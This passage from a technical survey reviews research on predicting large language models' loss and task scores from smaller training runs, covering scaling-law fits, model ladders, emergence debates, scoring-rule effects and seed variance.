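Research groups have since published sets of small and large runs, with errors for each task. For *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024), Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of web text. They wanted a scaling law that also covers over-training, the practice of training a small model on more text than is optimal. Meta's Llama 2 7B, for example, was trained on about 290 tokens per parameter.

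They rewrote the Hoffmann law in terms of compute and M, the number of tokens per parameter:

loss = E + (aM^η + bM^(−η)) C^(−η)

This version assumes that parameters and data have the same exponent, and η is half of it. The M^η term is the penalty for a small network, and the M^(−η) term is the penalty for too little text. M changes the height of the curve but not the rate at which the reducible loss falls with compute.

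With η at 0.15, close to the value that Hoffmann and colleagues' constants imply, over-training raises loss only modestly. A model trained on 32 times the best number of tokens per parameter has about 14% more reducible loss than a well-balanced model trained with the same compute. A developer could close that gap by training the over-trained model with about 2.4 times the compute, and it would still be 3.7 times smaller than the well-balanced one.

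To test the law, Gadre and colleagues tried 435 small configurations, kept four good ones, and fitted the constants to five runs with at most 411 million parameters. They then predicted the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens and a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on 138 billion. Each large run used roughly 300 times the compute of the five small runs together, and both predictions were within 0.7% of the actual loss. On a total loss of 2.00, that error would be 0.014, which is about 5% of the reducible loss calculated earlier for GPT-3, or about the improvement a developer gets from a third more compute.

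For task scores they used an exponential curve:

average error = ε − k e^(−γL)

L is the loss, ε is the error rate that very weak models approach, and k and γ set how quickly errors fall as the loss improves. This fit needed a larger model than the loss fit did, so the researchers added one with 1.4 billion parameters, which accounts for about 90% of the fit's compute. The table shows how far their predictions for the 6.9-billion-parameter models were from the measured error rates, as a percentage of those rates.

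| Training text | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag | Average of 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 29.0% | 15.0% | 16.8% | 79.6% | 0.14% |
| RedPajama | 5.2% | 14.4% | 8.4% | 25.7% | 0.05% |
| RefinedWeb | 26.1% | 16.6% | 1.9% | 82.0% | 2.94% |

An average score across tasks is easier to predict than the score on a single task, because noise in the separate scores partly cancels and no single task can change the average much. If the score on one task unexpectedly rises by 34 points, the average of 17 tasks rises by only two. A developer who cares about that one task therefore learns little from an accurate prediction of the average.

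The choice of tasks also helped. Gadre and colleagues started with 46 tasks and kept the 17 on which at least one model of about 154 million parameters scored 10 points or more above chance, so at least one small model had already begun to learn each task in the average. They report that adding tasks near chance does not invalidate the result, but scores on such tasks are easy to predict as long as they stay flat.

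The 0.05% error on RedPajama should not be taken as typical. Leaving the 1.4-billion-parameter model out of the fit raised the error for the same prediction to 10.64%. Even with that model included, the prediction for the average error of the over-trained 1.4-billion-parameter model was off by 3.6%.

### Separate forecasts for each task

Bhagia and colleagues attempted the harder problem of predicting performance on individual tasks. They used a model ladder, a set of small models of increasing size trained in the same way as the large one. The ladder has four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, each trained on 1, 2, 5 and 10 times the usual 20 tokens per parameter. The targets were two OLMo 2 models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on about 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion trained on 5 trillion. The 16 ladder runs together took less than 1% of the compute used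 to train the two targets. By the 6ND rule, the targets used about 80 and 200 times the compute of the largest ladder run.

On eight multiple-choice tests, the predictions were off by an average of 3.8 percentage points for the smaller target model and 4.2 for the larger. On four of the tests, MMLU, HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa, both predictions were within 2 points. HellaSwag was among the easiest tests to predict, although it had the largest prediction error of the individual tests in Gadre and colleagues' table. Differences in the formulas and in the sizes of the small models could both contribute to this discrepancy. Gadre and colleagues also used the loss on general text, while Bhagia and colleagues used the loss on the correct answers. In addition, Gadre and colleagues expressed their errors relative to the error rate, which makes a miss look larger when a model gets most questions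 right.

Bhagia and colleagues also measured the error from each step separately. The table gives the errors for the 7-billion-parameter target as percentages of the measured values. WinoGrande and BoolQ are additional tests that they left out of the main eight because the scores were too noisy.

| Test | Predicted loss | Predicted accuracy, using the true loss | Predicted accuracy, using the predicted loss |
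|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.3% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| MMLU | 1.3% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| PIQA | 2.0% | 2.3% | 1.0% |
| Social IQa | 4.3% | 4.7% | 2.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 11.7% | 1.0% | 4.2% |
| ARC-Easy | 13.3% | 4.5% | 9.4% |
| OpenBookQA | 1.3% | 8.2% | 10.6% |
| ARC-Challenge | 7.0% | 7.6% | 16.9% |
| WinoGrande | 4.5% | 23.7% | 8.9% |
| BoolQ | 11.4% | 4.3% | 1.8% |

On ARC-Challenge, both steps made the predicted accuracy too low. The predicted loss was too high, and the S-curve underestimated accuracy even when given the true loss. On WinoGrande, the S-curve alone was off by 23.7%, but the error in the predicted loss partly offset this, so the complete forecast was off by only 8.9%. A small final error therefore doesn't show that both steps were accurate.

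An invented four-option test shows how much an error in the predicted loss can affect a forecast of accuracy. As loss falls, accuracy on the test rises from 25% to 100% along a logistic curve with a midpoint at a loss of 0.80 and a steepness of 8. A model at the midpoint scores 62.5%, but a forecaster who overestimates its loss by 7% would predict 54.2%, about 8 points too low. For a model with a loss of 0.40, which scores 97.1%, the same 7% error lowers the forecast by less than one point. Forecasts are therefore most sensitive to errors in the loss on tests where scores are changing fastest, which are usually the tests most informative to a developer about the next model.

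Multiple-choice accuracy depends on the probability a model gives to the wrong answers as well as the right one. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) identifies this as the reason such scores are hard to predict. Bhagia and colleagues tried an intermediate loss that takes the wrong answers into account, but their prediction errors on MMLU and HellaSwag became much larger.

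They also tried the ordinary loss on general web text. For the smaller target, this cut the error on ARC-Challenge from 16.9% to 1.4%, but raised the error on HellaSwag from 1.4% to 4.5%. They could see which loss worked best for each test because they already had the targets' scores, which someone forecasting an untrained model would not have. They generally recommend the loss on the correct answers, which should carry over better to tests unlike general web text.

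To identify in advance which predictions to distrust, Bhagia and colleagues suggest looking at how much the largest ladder model's results fluctuate over its last ten checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). Across the ten tests in the table, fluctuation in the loss had a correlation of 0.82 with the error of the S-curve. But without WinoGrande, which has both the largest fluctuation and the largest error, their figures give a correlation of only about 0.33. Fluctuation may still help identify a very noisy test, but it does little to show which of the other tests will have larger prediction errors.

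### Skipping the loss

Krajewski and colleagues argue that forecasters do better without the intermediate loss. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens, in 130 experiments, and tested them on twelve tasks that included school mathematics and programming. For models with 20 tokens per parameter, they fitted a curve from compute straight to each score:

−log Q = A / C^α

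Q is normalised accuracy, and the only two constants, A and α, are specific to the task. If Q is 50% and each tenfold increase in compute halves −log Q, two such increases raise Q to 71% and then 84%. The curve is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of compute. It closely resembles OpenAI's law for HumanEval, except that OpenAI took the logarithm for each problem before averaging.

They fitted the curves to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and predicted runs up to 6.7 times larger. In their comparison of methods, the direct formula had an average error of 1.5 percentage points, compared with 4.7 for two-step prediction with an S-curve and 4.4 with a straight line. The direct formula's average error is somewhat higher in their task-by-task results, at 2.0 points, with errors ranging from 0.5 on the science test SciQ to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

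A more flexible direct formula, which allows one bend in the curve, matched the runs used for fitting more closely but predicted the larger runs slightly less well, with an average error of 2.0 points in the same comparison. A close fit to small models is therefore poor evidence that a formula will predict larger ones well.

Two extensions make the direct method more useful. The first replaces compute with separate terms for parameters and tokens, so that it also covers over-trained models. Its predictions of held-out scores were off by 1.8 points on average. The second predicts the chance that at least one of several attempts at a programming problem will succeed. Its predictions were off by 2.8 points on HumanEval runs with more compute or more attempts than the runs used to fit it.

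Bhagia and colleagues had found the opposite. When they predicted accuracy directly from parameters and tokens, their average error was more than 30 points for both targets. Those targets used 80 to 200 times the compute of the largest ladder run, whereas Krajewski and colleagues extrapolated by less than a factor of ten. Bhagia and colleagues also had only 16 runs, with varying amounts of over-training, while Krajewski and colleagues could fit each two-constant curve to dozens of runs with the same ratio of text to parameters.

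The direct formula may be more reliable because it has fewer constants to get wrong. Two-step prediction can use results from models that still score at chance, because their loss on the correct answers may already be improving while accuracy stays flat. Krajewski and colleagues had to discard runs that scored less than 5 points above chance. Their results favour the direct formula for short extrapolations on tasks that small models can already do. Neither study settles which approach is better over a hundredfold increase in compute.

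The table compares the forecasts so far. Most of the distances come from the 6ND rule and are approximate.

| Forecast | Largest target | Target's compute, relative to the largest run in the fit | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, HumanEval | GPT-4 | at least 1,000 | small for most groups of problems (no figures) |
| Gadre and colleagues, loss | 6.9 billion parameters | 280 | 0.7% |
| Gadre and colleagues, average of 17 tasks | 6.9 billion parameters | 24 | 0.05% to 2.9% of the error rate |
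| Bhagia and colleagues, 8 separate tasks | 13 billion parameters | 200 | 4.2 points on average |
| Krajewski and colleagues, 12 separate tasks | 17 billion parameters | up to 6.7 | 1.5 to 2.0 points on average |

### Trends that change with the set-up

In 2025, Lourie and colleagues reanalysed all 46 of Gadre and colleagues' tasks, including the 29 left out of the average. A straight-line relation closely fitted 18 of the 46, or 39%. They sorted the other 28 into five kinds of irregular behaviour: scores that fell as the loss improved, rose and then fell, showed no trend, were too noisy to read, or stayed flat and then jumped.

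Some of the other 61% of tasks may still be predictable. They counted a sudden rise as irregular even where an S-curve might describe it, because such a curve is difficult to extrapolate. Most of the models were also small, and some tasks without a trend may have been too hard for them. The two studies agree more than their titles suggest. Gadre and colleagues had found that small models scored clearly above chance on only 17 of the 46 tasks, and had warned that individual tasks were hard to predict. But the 39% figure reflects only how well a line fits existing results, which does not guarantee accurate forecasts.

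Lourie and colleagues also showed that the choice of text for measuring loss can reverse a conclusion. They compared models trained on C4, a collection of web pages, with models trained on RedPajama by measuring the loss of both on the same text. When that text was C4, both groups of models followed the same curve on HellaSwag. When it was computer code, the C4 models appeared much better at any given loss.

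On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, RedPajama looked better than C4 when loss was measured on C4, but worse when loss was measured on code. This is probably because RedPajama contains code. Training on code lowers a model's loss on code without necessarily improving its conversation, so models trained on RedPajama and C4 can have the same loss on code but differ in other abilities.

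Details of the test matter too. Lourie and colleagues compared Gadre and colleagues' results with those from DataDecide, a public collection of small models trained on many different datasets. Ten tasks appeared in both, and three of them showed clearly different trends:

- CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in Gadre and colleagues' results but followed a clean curve in DataDecide. Gadre and colleagues had used fewer answer options per question.
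- BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in DataDecide, because those models covered too narrow a range of losses. A trend appeared over the wider range in Gadre and colleagues' models.
- MMLU scores rose in both, but the shape of the curve and the amount of noise differed greatly.

The BoolQ result shows that an apparent lack of trend can come from the sample of models rather than the task. The CommonsenseQA result is a bigger problem for forecasters, because one group's curve may not hold for another group that formats the questions differently. Lourie and colleagues conclude that researchers must check for a predictable trend in their own set-up before relying on one. They also note that their evidence comes from only two projects and describes current practice, which better methods might improve.

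Predicting loss also has limits. In 2026 experiments, Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and successfully predicted the loss of a model eight times larger than the largest of them. They then repeated the fit with independent samples of 128 runs each. The curves agreed near the data but diverged farther from it, because each sample gave a very different estimate of the loss floor. With enough extrapolation, a comparison between two designs therefore depends on their floors, which are poorly known.

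Small models are also harder to tune. Lourie and colleagues tried random training settings and counted how many came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% did, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A developer who tunes every size with the same modest effort will therefore tend to underestimate how well the smallest models can perform, which steepens the curve and makes the forecast for the large model too optimistic.

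### Reading more than the average loss

Two proposals from 2026 try to avoid these problems by giving the forecaster more information. Hu and colleagues replaced the fixed formula with NeuNeu ("neural neural scaling laws"), a neural network that learns from past training runs how scores tend to develop.

NeuNeu predicts a model's task score later in training, with a range of uncertainty. It uses the model's scores from early in training, the amount of compute between those scores, and the probability the model assigns to each of 256,000 tokens of ordinary text. Hu and colleagues trained NeuNeu on 144 runs from DataDecide, covering models of 90 million to 1 billion parameters, with 66 tasks per run. They tested it on runs that were not in its training data, including models of up to 12 billion parameters and one with a different architecture.

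Hu and colleagues' model had an average error of 1.99 percentage points, against 3.56 for the S-curves. It also did better than the S-curves on 13 tasks left out of its training, even though each S-curve had been fitted to its own task. In predicting which of two runs would end with the higher score, it was right 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the S-curves. Its uncertainty ranges were close to accurate, as those meant to contain 80% of the true scores contained 77.6%.

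The gain was uneven across tests. The error fell from 4.0 points to 0.5 on HellaSwag, but only from 6.5 to 5.3 on BoolQ. Guessing the average score from the training data would have given an error of 7.0 on BoolQ.

The token probabilities helped, but a version of the network without any loss information achieved about 90% of the improvement. Most of the benefit came from the early scores and from having learned how such scores usually develop. An existing network trained on artificial learning curves also received the early scores but did only about as well as the S-curves, so early scores alone were not enough.

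Unlike a model ladder, NeuNeu needs the first 20% of the run it predicts, so a developer can't use it to decide whether to start that run. It could help them decide whether to continue. The S-curves were given the true later loss but not the new model's results on the task.

Patel and colleagues changed the forecaster's measurement to how well a model predicts what comes next at each token of a written solution to a problem. A model that cannot solve a problem may still predict many steps of a good solution. Human experts or stronger models can write the solutions, and in these experiments models wrote them.

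From each solution they calculate ten statistics, such as how often the correct next token is among the model's five likeliest, and average each one using eight different token weightings, which gives 80 "proxy metrics". To choose one for a forecast, they fit a curve to the first half of the available checkpoints and keep the metric that best predicts the second half.

One experiment used checkpoints up to step 80,000 of a single OLMo-3-7B training run to predict scores on ten tests at step 1.4 million, after about 18 times as much compute. The average error was 2.4 points with proxy metrics, 5.9 with the loss on general text and 5.5 with compute alone. Proxy metrics gave the best forecast on five of the ten tests, but on OpenBookQA their forecast was off by 6.9 points, while the forecast from compute was almost exact. Because there was only one run and one final score per test, some of these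 results must be luck.

One study used models of 4 to 90 million parameters to rank 25 collections of training text by how well a 1-billion-parameter model trained on each would score. The best proxy metric picked the better of two collections more than 85% of the time, using about a hundred-thousandth of the larger model's compute. Ranking the collections by the small models' test scores took roughly 10,000 times more compute to reach the same accuracy.

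Loss is least reliable as a guide when the training data changes. Lourie and colleagues (2026) restrict their method to improvements in the model with the data held fixed. A developer can then choose the design that reaches each loss with less compute, without forecasting any task score. Comparing datasets requires another measure, and proxy metrics may provide one. But picking the better of two datasets is easier than predicting the score either will produce. Patel and colleagues found that no single proxy metric works best everywhere, and they have not tested how much their results depend on how they choose one.

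### Larger models and post-training

Bhagia and colleagues used the same ladder for the largest target in these research studies, an OLMo 2 model with 32 billion parameters trained on 6 trillion tokens. Their errors were larger than for the smaller targets, and the noisier tests were again harder to predict. Training the 32-billion-parameter model took about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a seventeenth of Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. OpenAI's forecasts were for a much larger model, but they covered only one loss measurement and one set of programming problems.

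These studies mostly predict performance on tasks that small models can already do. Bhagia and colleagues left for later work the multiple-choice tests in which a model answers with a letter, which were too hard for their ladder models. Patel and colleagues included hard mathematics, science and programming tests for OLMo-3-7B, but on those they extrapolated proxy metrics, not scores. None of these studies tests whether a ladder can predict performance on long tasks in which a model uses tools and has to recover from its own mistakes.

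Post-training is a larger gap. Gadre and colleagues, Bhagia and colleagues, and Krajewski and colleagues all predict the performance of models that have only been pretrained. This may have mattered little for some tests in 2023, since OpenAI found that GPT-4 did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions before and after post-training. But Krajewski and colleagues warn that further training and fine-tuning can change task scores and may require new terms in the formula. Patel and colleagues tracked their proxy metrics through the post-training of OLMo-3-7B-Think and extrapolated them to nearly twice the compute, with an average error of 3.8% of each metric's range. This was a short extrapolation within one run, and it doesn't predict how the same post-training would change a larger model's scores.

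## Tasks that jump, stall or get worse with scale

Forecasts from small models are least reliable when all the small models score at chance. Extending their flat line of scores predicts that a larger model will fail too, although it may do well. On some of the tasks that Lourie and colleagues reanalysed, scores stayed flat and then jumped, and on others they fell as the loss improved.

### Emergence

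*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller models don't, so extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it.

Wei and colleagues give the example of an arithmetic test from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. It covers three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, then improved sharply. Google's LaMDA models did the same, but only at 68 billion parameters and 10^23 FLOP. The threshold therefore depends on the model family as well as the task, and Wei and colleagues note that better training data may lower it.

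Another example is Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. With one solved example in the prompt, even the largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models did no better than guessing. Brown and colleagues suspected that GPT-3 struggled because it reads text only from left to right, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads in both directions. PaLM also reads only from left to right, but it scored above chance once Google had scaled it to 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, about eight times GPT-3's compute. A forecaster in 2020 could plausibly have predicted, wrongly, that scaling up left-to-right models would not improve their scores on this task.

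Wei and colleagues also measured the loss on the correct answers for six BIG-Bench tasks. It fell with scale even among models that scored near chance, so small models were making progress that the scoring rule did not capture. However, the researchers could not use the loss to predict when the score would rise.

### When the whole answer has to be right

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argue that many of these jumps come from the scoring rule. Suppose an answer is L tokens long, the model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent. Then the chance that the whole answer is right is

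accuracy ≈ p^L

The table works this out for a ten-token answer.

| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 4 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3 | 3% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

As accuracy per token rises from 50% to 70%, the model makes two fewer errors per answer, but its score under exact matching barely changes. The rise from 80% to 95% removes only one and a half errors per answer, yet it raises the score from 11% to 60%. A short test also hides the early progress, because a model in either of the first two rows would often score zero on 100 questions.

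Schaeffer and colleagues assume that the loss per token falls as a power of the number of parameters, N, which gives

accuracy ≈ exp(−L (N/c)^α)

where c is a constant and α is negative. In this formula, a longer answer leaves the shape of the curve unchanged on a logarithmic size axis and moves it toward larger models. If α is −0.5, a model needs 100 times more parameters to reach a given score on ten-token answers than on one-token answers. Answer length therefore explains why a rise comes late better than why it is steep.

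Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Scores jumped with scale when answers had to match exactly, but the same outputs improved smoothly when the researchers counted how many tokens they would have to insert, delete or replace to correct each answer. When they added more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance under exact matching.

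For other model families, they had to rely on published results. They found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities Wei had listed for BIG-Bench appeared under just two scoring rules, exact matching and multiple-choice accuracy. That percentage is hard to interpret alone because these are also two of the most common ways to score a language test. In a more direct check, they rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice results with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct values, which are 1 for the right option and 0 for the others.

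Some jumps may also be due to chance. BIG-Bench has about 220 tasks, each with about 40 possible scoring rules, and results from about ten model families. That makes about 88,000 combinations, and a few would look like jumps even if performance never changed suddenly.

The assumption that errors are independent is wrong, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, and it affects the result considerably. If a model gets 80% of tokens right but all its errors fall in the same answers, it gets 80% of the answers right rather than 11%. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) reviews evidence that errors do cluster. In one analysis it cites, only 9% of tokens in ordinary text were "key" tokens. A model's loss on those tokens tracked its task performance very closely, while its loss on the rest hardly tracked it.

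GPT-3's arithmetic results depart from the rule in the other direction. Brown and colleagues report that the largest model got 25 to 26% of four-digit sums right. If each digit is treated as one token, this implies about 71% accuracy per digit, which would give about 18% on five-digit sums, but the measured figure was 9 to 10%. Longer sums seem to have a higher error rate per digit, as well as more digits to get wrong.

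The scoring-rule argument explains how steady progress can look sudden, and it gives forecasters something to measure while the score is still near zero. The jump still matters, because a program with one wrong token may not run, and a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, Wei replies that for arithmetic only the right answer matters. In the same article, the computer scientist Tianshi Li objects that one can't tell from the argument when, or under which scoring rules, a sudden improvement will appear.

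Forecasting a smooth quantity first, such as per-token accuracy, is also risky, because raising it to a power to get the task score magnifies any error. A forecaster who expects 95% accuracy per token will predict a score of 60% on ten-token answers, but if the true accuracy is 93%, the model will score 48%.

Schaeffer and colleagues do not claim that real jumps are impossible. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) gives an example of one, using an artificial retrieval task. A transformer, the type of network behind GPT models, needs a minimum number of layers to solve this task at a given difficulty, and changing the scoring rule would not enable a network with fewer layers to solve it. It is unknown how many everyday tasks have such a minimum.

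### Arithmetic, scrambled words and tokens

Arithmetic and word scrambling jumped most clearly in Finnveden's 2020 graphs. In a comment on that post, the writer Gwern Branwen attributed both jumps to the way GPT-3's text is cut into tokens. The tokeniser may turn one number into a single token and a similar number into two unequal pieces, and it turns most common words into single tokens, which hides their letters from the model. On this view, addition is easy, but learning which digits or letters each token contains is hard. A model can't apply the method for either task until it has memorised enough of these correspondences, and its score then rises quickly.

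If Branwen's account is right, splitting numbers into single digits, or letting the model see the same text cut up in many different ways, should make learning curves much smoother and let far smaller models match GPT-3. The scoring-rule argument doesn't imply this, though both explanations could be true. GPT-3 did far better on words with inserted symbols than on reversed words. This may also fit Branwen's account, because inserted symbols tend to break a word into small pieces that expose its letters, but reversing a word may simply be harder.

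Later evidence supports part of the account. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) found that the way numbers are split into tokens still affected GPT-5's arithmetic. GPT-5's tokeniser cuts a long number into groups of three digits and puts any one or two left over into a shorter token. The model was significantly more accurate on numbers whose length is a multiple of three, which leave no short token. Most of its errors came from lining up digits incorrectly.

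The evidence for memorisation is weaker. If models fail because they have not seen a number's token often enough, they should make more errors on numbers with rarer tokens. *Tokenization counts* (2024) tested this in GPT-3.5's arithmetic and found little or no effect. But GPT-3.5 may have been past the stage that Branwen described, so the result is less informative about the small models in the 2020 graphs.

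### How wrong options spoil a multiple-choice forecast

Multiple-choice answers can be a single token long, so answer length cannot explain jumps on these tests. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer and a larger group went through the calculation of a score for five model families on twelve multiple-choice tests, and checked at each step how closely the result for each question tracked training compute.

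Scoring a multiple-choice question starts with the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the right answer, out of everything it could have written. Exponentiating this gives the probability, and dividing that by the total probability of all the listed options gives the right answer's share. The model scores 1 if the right answer has the largest share and 0 otherwise.

On ARC-Challenge, the log probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of the questions. Removing the logarithm did not change how models ranked. Dividing the probability by the total for all the options left only about 40% of questions with such a strong correlation, and converting the result to a score of 0 or 1 reduced that share further. The correlation weakened in the same order for most of the other tests and model families.

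The division makes performance harder to predict because it brings in the wrong options. Suppose the right answer has a 40% share on a four-option question. The model gets the question right if the three wrong options have 20% each, but wrong if one of them has the remaining 60%. A forecaster who knew the 40% exactly still could not tell which would happen.

A larger model can get a question wrong that a smaller model got right, even though the larger model gives the right answer a higher probability. In this invented example, the larger model gives the right answer ten times the probability that the smaller one does.

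| | Right answer | First wrong option | Second wrong option | Third wrong option | Right answer's share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 0.0010 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 40% | right |
| Larger model | 0.0100 | 0.0200 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 31% | wrong |

The group found that larger models usually give more probability to both right and wrong options, presumably because they get better at recognising plausible answers. But for a given probability on the right answer, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

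Averaging over many questions does not remove the problem. Moving probability from one wrong option to another changes the score only if one of them is close to overtaking the right answer, so gains on some questions need not cancel losses on others. A forecaster would have to predict the probability of each wrong option on each question. The group left open whether anyone can do this accurately. Bhagia and colleagues tried to take wrong answers into account, which made their forecasts worse on two major tests.

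These results also weaken one remedy from the 2023 paper, the Brier score. The score is smooth, but it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options, and it tracked compute hardly any better than the right answer's share of the probability did.

### Attempts to see a jump coming

A model that scores zero on a task may still be improving, and letting it try many more times can reveal this. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a version of this approach called PassUntil, which samples answers to a question until one or two are correct, then divides the number of correct answers by the number of attempts. With a limit of 100,000 attempts, it can measure success rates as low as about one in 100,000.

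They trained models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters and used them to predict the scores of a model with 2.4 billion. Their formula has the same form as Krajewski and colleagues' direct formula, but uses parameters in place of compute. They fitted it in two ways, first to each test's average score and then to each question separately. For questions that small models almost never solved, the second method also used the loss on the correct answer. The table gives success rates in percent.

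| Test | Measured | Predicted from the test average | Predicted question by question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, models trained on code | 5.99 | 6.55 | 5.99 |
| HumanEval, models trained on code and general text | 4.28 | 5.19 | 4.40 |
| Date Understanding | 0.346 | 0.377 | 0.352 |
| Emoji Movie (naming a film from emojis) | 0.261 | 0.238 | 0.311 |

The first forecast was off by only 0.05% of the measured value, but the one for Emoji Movie was off by 19%. All the measured scores are below 6%, so the experiment covers only the beginning of the rise. The extrapolation was also short. These models had about 20 training tokens per parameter, so compute grows with the square of size, and the target used about 2.6 times the compute of the largest model in the fit. PassUntil does not work on multiple-choice tests, where lucky guesses would hide a success rate of one in 100,000.

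Even with such precise measurements, some tasks did not follow the formula. Hu and colleagues tested eight tasks in which the model has to pick up an unusual pattern from a few examples. On five of them, scores improved faster and faster relative to the formula as the models grew, which they call "accelerated emergence". A forecast fitted to the small models would be too low for these tasks. On the other three, the smallest models had too few successes to show the shape of the curve.

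Multi-step reasoning is a common explanation for emergence, but it would have the opposite effect on Hu and colleagues' curves, slowing progress relative to the formula. The steps that improve quickly account for most of the early progress, and the slowest step then limits the score. Hu and colleagues suggest instead that a model may have two ways of solving a task. One works a little even in small models but improves slowly, and the other starts out far worse but improves quickly and eventually overtakes the first. A curve combining two such methods fitted their results better, but they fitted it after seeing the results and did not use it to predict a larger model's performance.

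Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, looked for thresholds in the loss rather than in size or compute. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. Models with the same loss did about equally well on twelve tests, whatever their size. On eight of the tests, scores rose steadily from the start as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU, a Chinese exam test called C-Eval, and the school mathematics test GSM8K in English and Chinese. Scores on these stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise.

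Du and colleagues still found a threshold when they replaced accuracy on MMLU and C-Eval with smooth measures. The probability of the right answer also stayed flat while the loss was above 2.2. The Brier score improved earlier, but only toward 0.75, the score for giving each of four options a 25% probability. A model can improve this way by becoming less confident in wrong answers, without learning to answer any of the questions. This could explain some of the smooth progress that Schaeffer and colleagues found in LaMDA's Brier scores.

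Du and colleagues found the threshold only after models had crossed it, and their method cannot predict a threshold that no model has reached. They add that there may be no new thresholds at larger scales. Within one series of models, a developer who knows a threshold can use a scaling law to work out how large a model must be to reach it. But the threshold of 2.2 applies only to the text and tokeniser that Du and colleagues used.

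Of the three methods, only that of Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, predicts the start of a rise from models still at chance. They found that fine-tuning on a task makes the rise begin in a weaker model, one with a higher loss, and that using more examples makes it begin earlier. So they fine-tuned small models on different numbers of examples, measured where each rise began, and extrapolated back to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt.

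They describe the score as a flat line followed by a straight slope:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the loss, B is the score from guessing, A is the steepness of the rise, and E is the loss at which the rise begins. E depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

E = k (log D)^α + C

The constants k, α and C come from the fine-tuned models. Setting D to the number of examples in the prompt then gives the predicted starting point for a model without fine-tuning.

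Snell and colleagues fitted this to saved copies of one 3-billion-parameter model, OpenLLaMA, from different points in its training, and checked the forecasts against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions. All four predictions came within 0.1 of the true loss. By leaving out the best of the small models, they measured how early they could have made a successful forecast, as a multiple of the compute in the best model they used:

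- 4.3 times for MMLU
- 3.9 times for GSM8K
- 2.3 times for CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical
- 1.9 times for CommonsenseQA

They counted any forecast within 0.1 as a success, which is generous. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, a 3-billion-parameter model trained with 10^22 FLOP would need about five times more compute, used efficiently, to lower its loss by 0.1. The margin is therefore about as large as the difference they were trying to predict, although many of their forecasts were much closer.

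On APPS, a hard programming test, Meta's Llama 2 models solved at most 0.16% of problems, even with 70 billion parameters. Snell and colleagues predicted that scores would begin to improve at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody has been able to check this forecast because Meta never released a Llama 2 model of that size.

*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* acknowledges that predicting the performance of models trained with four times as much compute is far short of OpenAI's HumanEval forecast, which covered a thousandfold increase. OpenAI had an easier problem because it left out the questions that its small models never solved. Fine-tuning may also help less on tasks that combine many different skills, such as those given to AI agents.

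### Differences between random seeds

The studies so far mostly treat a model of a given size as having one score, but the score can also depend on the seed, a number that sets the model's random starting parameters and the random order of its training data. Developers can seldom afford to train a large model more than once, so a scaling curve usually has a single run at each size.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers from hundreds of random seeds. In one task, they trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, some models did well and others failed, with few in between. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. A researcher with one run per size would probably have seen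 a jump.

Suppose that 20% of training runs succeed at the smallest of three model sizes, 50% at the middle size and 80% at the largest. A researcher who trains one model at each size has a 64% chance of seeing a single jump from failure to success, equally likely at the middle size or the largest. They also have a 20% chance of seeing a model succeed and a larger one fail. They could learn little from either pattern about the average effect of scale.

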